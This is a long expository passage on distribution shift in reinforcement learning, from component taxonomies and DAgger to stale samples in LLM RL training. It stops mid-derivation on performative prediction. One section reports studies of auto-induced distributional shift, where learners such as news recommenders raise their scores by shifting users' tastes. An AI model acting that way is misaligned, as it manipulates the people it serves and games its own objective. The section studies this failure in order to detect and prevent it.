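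The studies were hard to classify. One study trained an agent on some maze layouts and tested it on others. The earlier version classed this as a change in transition dynamics, and the later one as a change in the initial-state distribution. Similarly, the locked storeroom changes only how episodes start if the state includes whether the door is locked, but it changes the rules of movement if the state leaves the lock out. Background colours in a video game also count as part of the initial state, provided that the game draws the scene at the start and the agent observes it in the same way as before.

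Five years earlier, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues proposed a similar breakdown for a warehouse robot in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They listed hazards absent from training, such as a changed layout, an unusual starting position, noisy sensors and workers crossing the robot's path. They traced each one to one or two of five elements: the set of states, the set of actions, the rewards, the transition probabilities and the starting distribution.

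The policy isn't one of those elements, so they don't have to decide whether updating it counts as a shift. There is no separate element for observations either, so their scheme has to assign noisy sensors to another element. It does explicitly cover changes in the available actions, such as a robot losing its reverse gear. They call a region novel if the agent could explore it during training but hasn't yet, and reserve OOD for samples from a different distribution. By their definitions, the open room that the agent has never entered would be novel but not OOD.

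### Why an agent can fail when nothing has shifted

Suppose an update sends the agent down a corridor it has never used, and it gets stuck behind a pillar. The building and the hardware haven't changed, so according to the taxonomy there has been no shift. A definition of novelty that excludes this case would be useless to someone who has to decide when to switch the agent off.

The two labels have different uses. Knowing which component changed helps an engineer find the cause of a problem, while knowing whether the agent's data contain states like the current one helps an operator decide whether to trust the agent. For the operator's decision, Fraunhofer's *Machine learning*, a page from the German research organisation behind the warehouse example, further distinguishes between situations the agent can handle and situations it knows. Detectors are usually built to check whether a situation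 is known because that is easier, on the assumption that everything new is dangerous.

I think this reply is right, but it limits what the taxonomy can do. An alarm should go off behind the pillar regardless of who caused the agent to be there. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They say the gap between a fixed dataset and the states a learned policy visits is not a component-level source of shift, and they leave it for future work.

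The cause matters once the alarm has gone off. If the agent's own update led it into the corridor, the old records remain true and the remedy is to collect more data there. If someone has moved the walls, more data will help only if the agent also stops relying on the records that are now wrong. A large replay buffer is an advantage in the first case and can be a handicap in the second. (Even in the first case, the agent still has to update its value estimates.)

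### Splitting a mismatch into two factors

When both the policy and the dynamics differ, one can ask how much each contributes. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) does this for agents that learn a model of the environment from a fixed dataset and then train partly on data from that model. Let $\mu$ and $\hat T$ be the policy and dynamics behind the training data, and let $\pi$ and $T$ be the learned policy and the real dynamics. If episodes start in the same way, then for any run $\tau$ that is possible under $\pi$ and $T$,

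$$\frac{P_{\text{train}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{deploy}}(\tau)}=\prod_t \frac{\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\;\frac{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The left side is how common the run is in training relative to when the learned policy acts in the real environment. The first factor on the right compares the dynamics and the second compares the policies. If the starting distributions also differ, their ratio is a third factor.

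Suppose a robot skids once in a run of ten moves. The training policy chose each move with probability 0.9, and the learned policy chooses each with probability 0.8, so the policy factor for the whole run is $(0.9/0.8)^{10}\approx 3.2$. The model gives the skid a probability of 2%, but on the real floor it is 6%, so the dynamics factor is 1/3 if the outcomes of the other moves are equally likely in both. The product is about 1.1, so the run is about as common in deployment as it was in training, but only because two large differences nearly cancel.

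Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging that sum over training runs gives the KL divergence of the training distribution from the deployment distribution, with one part for the dynamics and one for the policies. The dynamics part still depends on the training policy, because the average covers only the states that policy visits. An error in the model of a room contributes nothing if the policy never goes there.

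The paper uses the two factors to adjust the agent's reward, and estimates the adjustments with classifiers. This works because a classifier trained to tell two sources of data apart also estimates the ratio of their probabilities. Similar ratios can measure how well past data cover a new policy.

Neither factor alone shows that the world has changed. A dynamics factor far from 1 may mean that the learned model is wrong, and a policy factor far from 1 may result from ordinary learning.

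### Crossing old and new policy with old and new world

A more direct test is to run both versions of the policy in both versions of the world. Save the policy before and after the update, keep both versions of the environment, and switch off learning. Then run all four combinations and measure the share of states that a detector marks as unfamiliar, using the same detector, reference data and threshold each time. Suppose the results are as follows:

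| | Old world | New world |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 5% | 12% |
| New policy | 20% | 35% |

The 5% is the baseline, since even the old policy in the old world sometimes enters rare states. Changing only the policy adds 15 points, and changing only the world adds 7. If the two effects simply added up, changing both would give 27%. The actual figure is 35%, so the remaining 8 points come from the interaction:

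$$35-20-12+5=8.$$

An interaction like this could arise if the new policy favours a newly waxed corridor. The old policy rarely went there, so the wax had little effect on its results.

Without all four combinations of policy and world, the attribution depends on the order of the comparison. Someone who changes the policy first and the world second would attribute 15 points to each. Someone who changes the world first would attribute 7 points to the world and 23 to the policy. Reporting the 8-point difference separately is better than assigning it to either the policy or the world.

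The interaction also depends on the scale. The new policy multiplies the share of unfamiliar states by 4, and the new world multiplies it by 2.4. With no interaction on this relative scale, the two together would multiply the share by 9.6, to 48%. The actual share is 35%, so the interaction is negative. Percentage points are the more natural unit if each unfamiliar state does about the same harm.

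The estimate of the interaction is also noisy because it combines four measurements. If one state is sampled from each of 100 independent episodes per combination, the estimate's standard error is about 7 points, so an estimate of 8 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 2 points. Sampling many states from each episode helps less than sampling the same number from separate episodes, because neighbouring states are alike.

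The test is easiest in a simulator, where the old world is still available, whereas nobody can bring back last month's customers in a real warehouse. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* makes the related point that simulated environments justify stronger assumptions when measuring the causal effect of a shift. If the hardware or software has changed along with the weights, the test also needs a third factor, which one can check by running the same saved weights on the old and new systems and comparing the actions.

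### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

The test varies the policy and the world separately, but the old policy may have partly caused the changes in the world. For example, a news recommender that keeps showing people the same kind of article may change what they like to read. The test would attribute their new tastes to the world, although the recommender helped to create them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the shift is not auto-induced, because the predictor didn't cause the snow. Auto-induced shift is not always bad. A working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts.

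Krueger and colleagues are concerned with learners that improve their scores by changing the world when the designer didn't want them to. A recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, but also by making its users easier to predict. The incentive to change users can be present without having any effect, because the learning algorithm never connects its actions to their later consequences. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they built two very simple "unit tests" to find out which algorithms lead a learner to act on it.

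In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first number drops to zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance, $\sigma^2$, from the loss on the next step. If $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25, a learner that takes the next step into account can lower its total expected loss this way. The learner fails the test if it accepts the higher loss now to reduce the loss on the next step.

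In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The discount factor is zero, so the agent should maximize only its current reward, which means defecting. Cooperating most of the time counts as failure because the agent is giving up current reward to get more later.

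Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed the second. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of learning, called population-based training, without changing the loss or the reward. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, and more frequent copying made failure more likely.

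One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. The results with REINFORCE as the outer loop support this, because it led to cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training led to cooperation even with an interval of one step, probably because a learner's actions on successive steps are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so gets a better reward. A learner that switches to defection does well for one step and then suffers from its own previous defection.

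Q-learning, the method behind DQN, could be misled by the same correlation without any outer loop. It failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs when given an artificial start, with a fixed first state and an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, it always learned to defect. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but these runs are weak evidence of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

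The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners around several copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of the ordinary algorithms, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step.

Context swapping didn't work in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation. There, showing an article always raised a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Some drift was therefore built in, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase it. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At accuracies below 60%, it caused less drift than ordinary training,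 so only the stronger learners seem to have exploited the effect. Context swapping had little influence on the drift, probably because the copies of the environment diverged and a learner that suited one no longer suited the next.

These environments also expose a gap in the component taxonomy. In the first unit test, the rule connecting the learner's prediction to the next variance never changes. If the state includes that variance, no component has changed, so there is no shift, but if the state omits it, the world seems to have changed by itself. Deciding between these descriptions requires running two copies of the same world, with the same users and random seeds, and letting the learner's outputs reach the users in only one. Any drift in the other copy would have happened without the learner's influence. Some models of repeated retraining include both this drift and drift the learner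 causes.

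## Checking that past data cover the next policy

An agent chooses its next policy using data from its earlier ones. The new policy can lead it into states that those data barely cover, where its value estimates are little better than guesses.

### How small errors compound in imitation

The effect is easiest to calculate in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions, because the expert's data stay fixed and only the learner's behaviour changes. Let $T$ now be the number of steps in a run, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert at step $t$ of the expert's run, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the run. Ordinary supervised training lowers $\epsilon$, because its examples come from the expert's runs.

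Imagine the learner and the expert starting in the same state with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they visit the same states, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be in states that no demonstration contains. In the worst case it pays the full cost for that step and every later one, or $T-t+1$ in total. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

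$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t=T^2\epsilon.$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and points to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the bound is 10. A learner that errs at this constant rate and never recovers would make 4.9 mistakes per run on average. About nine runs in ten would be perfect and the rest would go wrong for about half their length, so a low average error can hide a few serious failures.

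Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats the cycle. If the policy tends to drift towards the edge of the road, the data soon contain examples of how to steer back.

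The analysis uses the learner's error rate $\epsilon$ on its own states. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If we replace the expert with the learner one step at a time, each replacement adds at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step. Over $T$ steps, the total extra cost is therefore at most $uT\epsilon$. If $u$ is about 1, this bound is 0.1 in our example, compared with 10 for plain copying.

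These figures indicate scale rather than predict results. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with $T$ but could easily exceed 0.1. Its $\epsilon$ is also different. It is the error of the best available policy on all the states in the pool, which may be larger because the pool is more varied. The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't generally have, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. It holds for the best policy from all the rounds, which may not be the last.

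Most importantly, the expert must be available to label the learner's states and able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of driving near the edge of a cliff, where DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Covering the learner's states doesn't help much if the training loss doesn't account for which ones are dangerous.

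### Measuring coverage

Most agents have no expert to ask, so they need to know how well their existing data cover a new policy. The basic measure is the density ratio. If $\mu(s,a)$ is how often a state and action occur in the data and $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often they would occur under the new policy, the ratio is

$$w_\pi(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If this ratio never exceeds $C$, an error that averages $\epsilon$ over the data averages at most $C\epsilon$ over the new policy's visits.

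If an update would send the agent that gave up visiting the storeroom back there in every episode, the ratio is 6.25 for the agent's whole history, where the storeroom makes up 16% of the data. It is 150 for the buffer of the last 300 episodes, where the room's share is 2/300, and infinite for the data from the last round, where the room doesn't appear. If value estimates are off by 0.01 on average over the data used, the error in the storeroom is guaranteed to be at most about 0.06 with the whole history and 1.5 with the buffer, while the last round's data guarantee no limit. Even the limit of 1.5 is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

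Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, use two quantities built from this ratio. The concentrability coefficient of a dataset is the largest ratio for any policy in a class $\Pi$ at any step $h$:

$$C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\mu)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h}\;\max_{s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

A low $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$ means that the data cover every policy the agent might choose. The offline algorithm fitted Q-iteration can then find a nearly optimal policy. The number of samples it needs depends on $C_{\mathrm{conc}}$, the length of a run, the desired accuracy and the size of the class of value functions, but not directly on the number of states. This result also requires completeness, which means that the class contains a function that fits the learning targets the algorithm computes from any function in the class.

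Coverability is the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\inf_{\mu}\,C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\mu).$$

Coverability depends on the environment and the class of policies, not on the data the agent has collected. If the building has eight rooms and the agent can go to any of them, data spread evenly over the rooms give a largest ratio of 8. No other distribution does better, because at least one room always gets an eighth of the data or less. An Atari game has an enormous number of screens, but its coverability can still be small if a few hidden game states determine what happens.

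Xie and colleagues proved that low coverability makes efficient exploration possible even if the agent doesn't know which data distribution would cover everything. Under completeness, an algorithm called GOLF, which always acts on the most optimistic value function that still fits its data, has a total shortfall in reward over $N$ episodes of at most about

$$T\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,N\log|\mathcal F|},$$

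where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions, and logarithmic factors in $N$ and $T$ are left out. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

Low coverability doesn't guarantee that past data cover the policy produced by a particular update. In a building with low coverability, the agent's buffer can still contain no visits to the storeroom. Xie and colleagues also found that data covering only the best policy can be enough for offline learning, but that the mere existence of such data is not enough for efficient exploration.

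### Why ratios for whole runs explode

Density ratios are hard to estimate in a large environment, but the probability of each action is usually recorded, so one can compare whole runs instead. If the environment hasn't changed, its dynamics cancel, and the ratio for a run is the product of the ratios for its actions. Weighting each old run by this product, a method called importance sampling, gives the right average for the new policy.

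A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step, so small differences between the policies compound. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a run of 100 steps, the run's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. A few such runs can dominate the estimate. One measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which as a fraction of the real sample size is $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, where $w$ is the weight. Suppose each step's ratio is independently 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The effective sample size is then 37% of the real one for 100-step runs and about 0.005% for 1,000-step runs, so a million of the longer runs would have an effective sample size of about 48.

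In a building, comparing states avoids part of this problem because the agent can reach the storeroom by many routes, and a new policy that takes an unusual route may still end up in familiar places. Language models don't have this advantage because their state includes all the text so far. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the density ratio of a state is exactly the product of the ratios for its tokens. A long response can therefore be far outside the old policy's data even if each of its tokens is almost as likely as before.

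### Keeping the next policy close

An alternative to measuring coverage after an update is to limit the update. This requires a bound on how much the visits can change when the choice of actions changes a little. Total variation, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) contains a proof that

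$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(d^{\pi'},d^{\pi})\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

A change in the action probabilities at one step changes the next state's distribution by at most the same amount. That change can persist through all later steps, with weights $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The average on the right is over the old policy's states, so one can estimate it from existing data. With $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 99, so an average change of 0.001 in the action probabilities can shift the distribution of visited states by at most about 0.1, but an average change of 0.01 allows an almost complete shift.

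Trust-region methods use this kind of bound to choose an update. They estimate the new policy's performance by reweighting actions to match the new policy while keeping the old policy's states. The error from using the old states grows with the square of the change in policy, so it is negligible for a very small update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses this fact to derive a guaranteed improvement. Its practical algorithm maximises the estimate while limiting the KL divergence between the policies. This also limits the total variation distance, because $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2\le\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

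Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the guarantee to language models, which usually get a single undiscounted reward at the end of a response. If rewards are at most $\xi$ in size, the true improvement from old policy $\mu$ to new policy $\pi$ is at least the estimated improvement minus

$$2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s))^2.$$

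For responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty stays below 0.1 only if no state's token probabilities change by more than about 0.0002. Updates that small would be useless. Another version of the bound uses average changes and is less strict for long responses. In practice, people use the idea of a trust region without the guarantee.

PPO applies this idea through clipping. For each token in the data, it computes the ratio $r$ of the new probability to the old one. Once $r$ leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO removes the incentive to move that token's probability further from its old value. Qi and colleagues object that PPO uses the ratio for only the one sampled token, whereas total variation is half the average of $|r-1|$ over all possible next tokens, weighted by their old probabilities.

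The ratio of a token's new probability to its old one can be a badly misleading measure of how far the policy has moved. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. Yet PPO allows a common token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the probability, because the ratio is only 0.81. DPPO instead estimates the actual divergence between the old and new policies and blocks updates that go too far by that measure. In the DPPO paper's tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, it trained faster and more stably than methods with ratio clipping.

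### Actions that nobody has tried

Good coverage of states is not enough if the data contain only one action in each. Many algorithms learn an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. They train it towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

a practice called bootstrapping because the target contains the function's own estimates.

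Hospital records may show a doctor giving one of two doses, while the formula takes the maximum over every possible dose. If the network overestimates the value of a dose that no doctor gave, the maximum can select it. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 0 and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. This error enters the target for the previous state and spreads from there to earlier ones. The offline learner never gives the dose, so it can't correct the estimate by seeing that the dose doesn't work.

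Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the actions in the data, or lower the values of actions outside it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that a uniform penalty also suppresses untried actions that would have been better. Their method, DOSER, trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the recorded actions. DOSER treats an action as OOD if the network reconstructs it poorly. A second network predicts the state that action would lead to. DOSER penalises the action if the predicted state is unfamiliar or has a lower value than the state the best recorded action would lead to, and otherwise gives it a bonus.

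Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially on data from mediocre policies. But the network that predicts the outcome of an untried action was trained only on recorded actions, so the method replaces some extrapolation in the value estimates with extrapolation in the predicted dynamics. The method should work best where similar actions have similar effects.

An agent that can act can also try the overrated action and see what happens. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), an article by Aviral Kumar and Abhishek Gupta, explains when this works. In a single-step task, the policy picks the actions it overrates, observes their true rewards and corrects the estimates, so it collects the most data where its errors do the most harm. Kumar and Gupta call this corrective feedback.

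It can fail when a task has several steps and the agent learns from bootstrapped targets, which are computed from its own value estimates. The paper's example is a tree of seven states with two actions in each. The values at the top depend on the estimates at the bottom, but the agent rarely visits each bottom state, and the network ties that state's value to the values of other states. The network can fit its targets at the top as closely as possible and still be wrong, because the targets are wrong. Updating the tree from the bottom up solves the problem with the same network.

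In one of their tests, learning failed even though the researchers gave the algorithm every transition in the environment, so poor exploration was not the cause. Their own algorithm, DisCor, gives less weight to data whose targets are probably inaccurate. On six simulated robot tasks, it raised SAC's success rate by about 50% on average. Fresh data therefore correct an overrated action reliably when its outcome is visible immediately, but much less reliably when the outcome depends on estimates for states the agent rarely sees.

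### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters that an agent generates its own data. They trained two networks with the same architecture on Atari games, using the same batches in the same order. One network, the active agent, generated all the training data by playing the games. The other, the passive agent, played only during evaluation.

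The passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent, although the active agent had learned the game from the same data with an identical network. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took and less closely related for other actions.

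Overestimation through bootstrapping only partly explained the passive agent's poor learning. In one variant, the passive agent used the active agent's targets, so both networks learned from the same inputs and targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn well in all but the easiest games.

In a stricter variant, the researchers copied a trained agent's network, froze the original and let it keep playing, while the copy continued to learn from the original's games. At the start, the copy's policy was the same as the one that produced the data, so every density ratio was 1. The copy's performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when the copy learned to predict the rewards that followed each action, without bootstrapping.

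This is a strong reason to check that the data cover the policies that training might produce, as concentrability does, and not only the current one. Suppose the frozen agent picks its preferred action 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among four. Each of the other three actions then appears in 0.25% of the records for a given state. A small error in the copy's estimates can make it prefer one of those actions, and the ratio for that choice becomes 400. The results of the copy's own choices are never added to its training data, so it can't use them to correct the error.

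Other variants support this explanation. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's performance came closer to the active agent's. Giving the passive agent a larger buffer slowed its decline but mostly didn't prevent it, and letting it make more updates on the same data made it perform worse. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

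Ostrovski and colleagues show that a value-learning agent without the safeguards that offline methods add needs some data about its own mistakes, and that a moderate amount can be enough. They also conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution, but their experiments don't establish anything that general. They studied value-learning agents without those safeguards, and they mention earlier work in which offline learning succeeded with all 200 million frames of a training run.

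### Stale and mismatched samples in language-model training

Large-scale reinforcement learning for language models has a version of this problem. The sampler, which writes the responses, can use different weights and arithmetic from the trainer, which updates the model.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two effects separately. Let $q$ be the sampler's probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability using the sampler's weights, and $p$ the trainer's probability using its current weights. Then

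$$\log\frac{p}{q}=\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

The first term on the right comes from stale weights and the second from numerical differences. In their experiments, a sampler with 8-bit numbers differed from the trainer by about 0.02 nats per token, or 2%, and this stayed roughly constant during training. Over a long response it added up to 8.9 nats, so the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for the whole response differed by a factor of about 7,300. With stale weights, the difference over a response grew by about 0.7 nats per training step.

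The factor of 7,300 did little harm by itself. With a suitable correction, the model trained as well as it did without the mismatch. What matters is whether the error affects later updates. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it can. A basic update raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the reward $R$. If $g$ is the gradient of that log-probability, the expected update after a given stretch of text is

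$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,g]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[g]+\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,g).$$

The covariance contains the useful information about which tokens lead to higher rewards. $\mathbb{E}_q[g]$ is zero when the sampler and trainer agree. When they differ, the other term pulls the trainer towards the sampler wherever the expected reward is positive and pushes it away wherever the expected reward is negative. This happens even if every response gets the same reward, so there is nothing to learn.

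This would be harmless if the teacher were fixed, and supervised training on another model's text is stable despite a far larger mismatch. Here, however, the teacher is the sampler, an imperfect copy of the trainer. After each update it receives the trainer's new weights and adds the same error to them, so the target moves with the trainer. Marek and Ryabinin correct for this with score centering, which subtracts $\mathbb{E}_q[g]$ from each token's gradient.

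They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model with an increasingly coarse sampler. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, training was stable without correction. When the sampler also stored its memory of the text in 4-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% accuracy and importance sampling with a cap on large ratios 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, capped importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. In a separate test with random noise in the sampler's weights, DPPO collapsed at about step 160, 80 or 20, depending on the amount of noise. Limiting the size of each update evidently doesn't remove a bias that recurs in every update.

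Stale weights need a different correction. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, with either an 8-bit sampler or one that kept its initial weights throughout. When the sampler and trainer matched, the model's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
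| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering gives the covariance under the sampler's probabilities, which are close to the trainer's in the 8-bit case but move further from them as the data become stale. Even the best correction for staleness recovered only part of the lost accuracy. PPO ended at 0% because Li and colleagues clipped its ratio against the trainer's policy just before each batch instead of the old policy that generated the text. Clipping this way limits how far each batch moves the policy, but the policy still moves further from the one that generated the data. Marek and Ryabinin's PPO runs did not collapse on stale data, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of reference policy.

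The faster the model changes, the fresher its samples must be for training to stay stable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of updates between synchronisations, $S$, and the learning rate, $\eta$. It used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, without correcting for staleness. In the main sweep, two Llama models stayed stable when $S\eta$ was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$. Doubling $S$ therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate.

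The time until collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on $S$. Runs collapsed after 32 updates at $\eta=10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and several unstable runs improved for a long time before collapsing. The collapse times are so neat partly because Song and colleagues could only date a collapse to the nearest synchronisation, and most settings had a single run. But four runs with $S=32$ and slightly lower learning rates lasted about 1,400 updates, so the boundary itself looks real.

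Engineers can also address the cause of the mismatch. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to do so, including using a more precise 16-bit number format in both programs and, for models that route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, replaying the sampler's routing choices during training. Marek and Ryabinin note that software that makes the two programs agree more exactly uses the hardware less efficiently and can't help with stale weights.

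It is less clear how much this mismatch matters in ordinary training, because most of the experiments above deliberately made it severe. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* uses a system in which the sampler and trainer agree exactly as a baseline. It found that mismatch alone could destabilise training in a wide range of set-ups, but that carefully chosen combinations of existing corrections came close to matching the baseline. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), however, capping or discarding extreme weights sometimes only delayed the collapse. Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a cap that is tighter for tokens the model is confident about, so that it distorts uncertain tokens less.

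The effective sample size is a practical warning sign. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that importance sampling kept training close to the matched case until step 11, when the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half. Their method therefore updates the sampler's model weights whenever that happens. On the smaller model, its accuracy of 31.7% was no higher than the combined correction's, but on the larger one it prevented collapses that token-by-token corrections had not. A KL divergence computed on the sampler's text failed to detect those collapses because it compares the two policies only in states that the old policy reached, and the new policy was failing in others.

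## Checking whether repeated retraining settles down

A system can drift far from where it began through many small steps, even if its earlier data covers each one well. If the cycle of acting and retraining eventually settles down, the data distribution stops changing and can serve as a fixed reference for judging new inputs. Otherwise, any reference distribution eventually goes out of date.

Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the data that later models learn from. Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues introduced it in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then. In one of its examples, a navigation app recommends the fastest road out of a concert, and so many drivers take it that it stops being the fastest. In another, a bank charges more interest to customers with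 a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

The distribution map $\mathcal D$ describes this response. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The average loss of model $\theta$ on the data that model $\theta'$ causes is

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta\mid\theta')=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta')}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

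Retraining uses data from the current model $\theta_t$ to pick the $\theta$ with the lowest $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta\mid\theta_t)$. A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if it has the lowest $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta\mid\theta_S)$ when all models are compared on the fixed data from $\theta_S$, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta\mid\theta)$, where each model is evaluated on the data it would cause.

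The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. This is a strong assumption for a news recommender, because readers whose tastes have changed don't change back when the platform restores last year's model.

### When retraining converges

Suppose a model predicts a single number, $\theta$, and the outcomes then average $1+a\theta$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, so the best prediction for any batch of data is its mean, and retraining gives

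$$\theta_{t+1}=1+a\,\theta_t.$$

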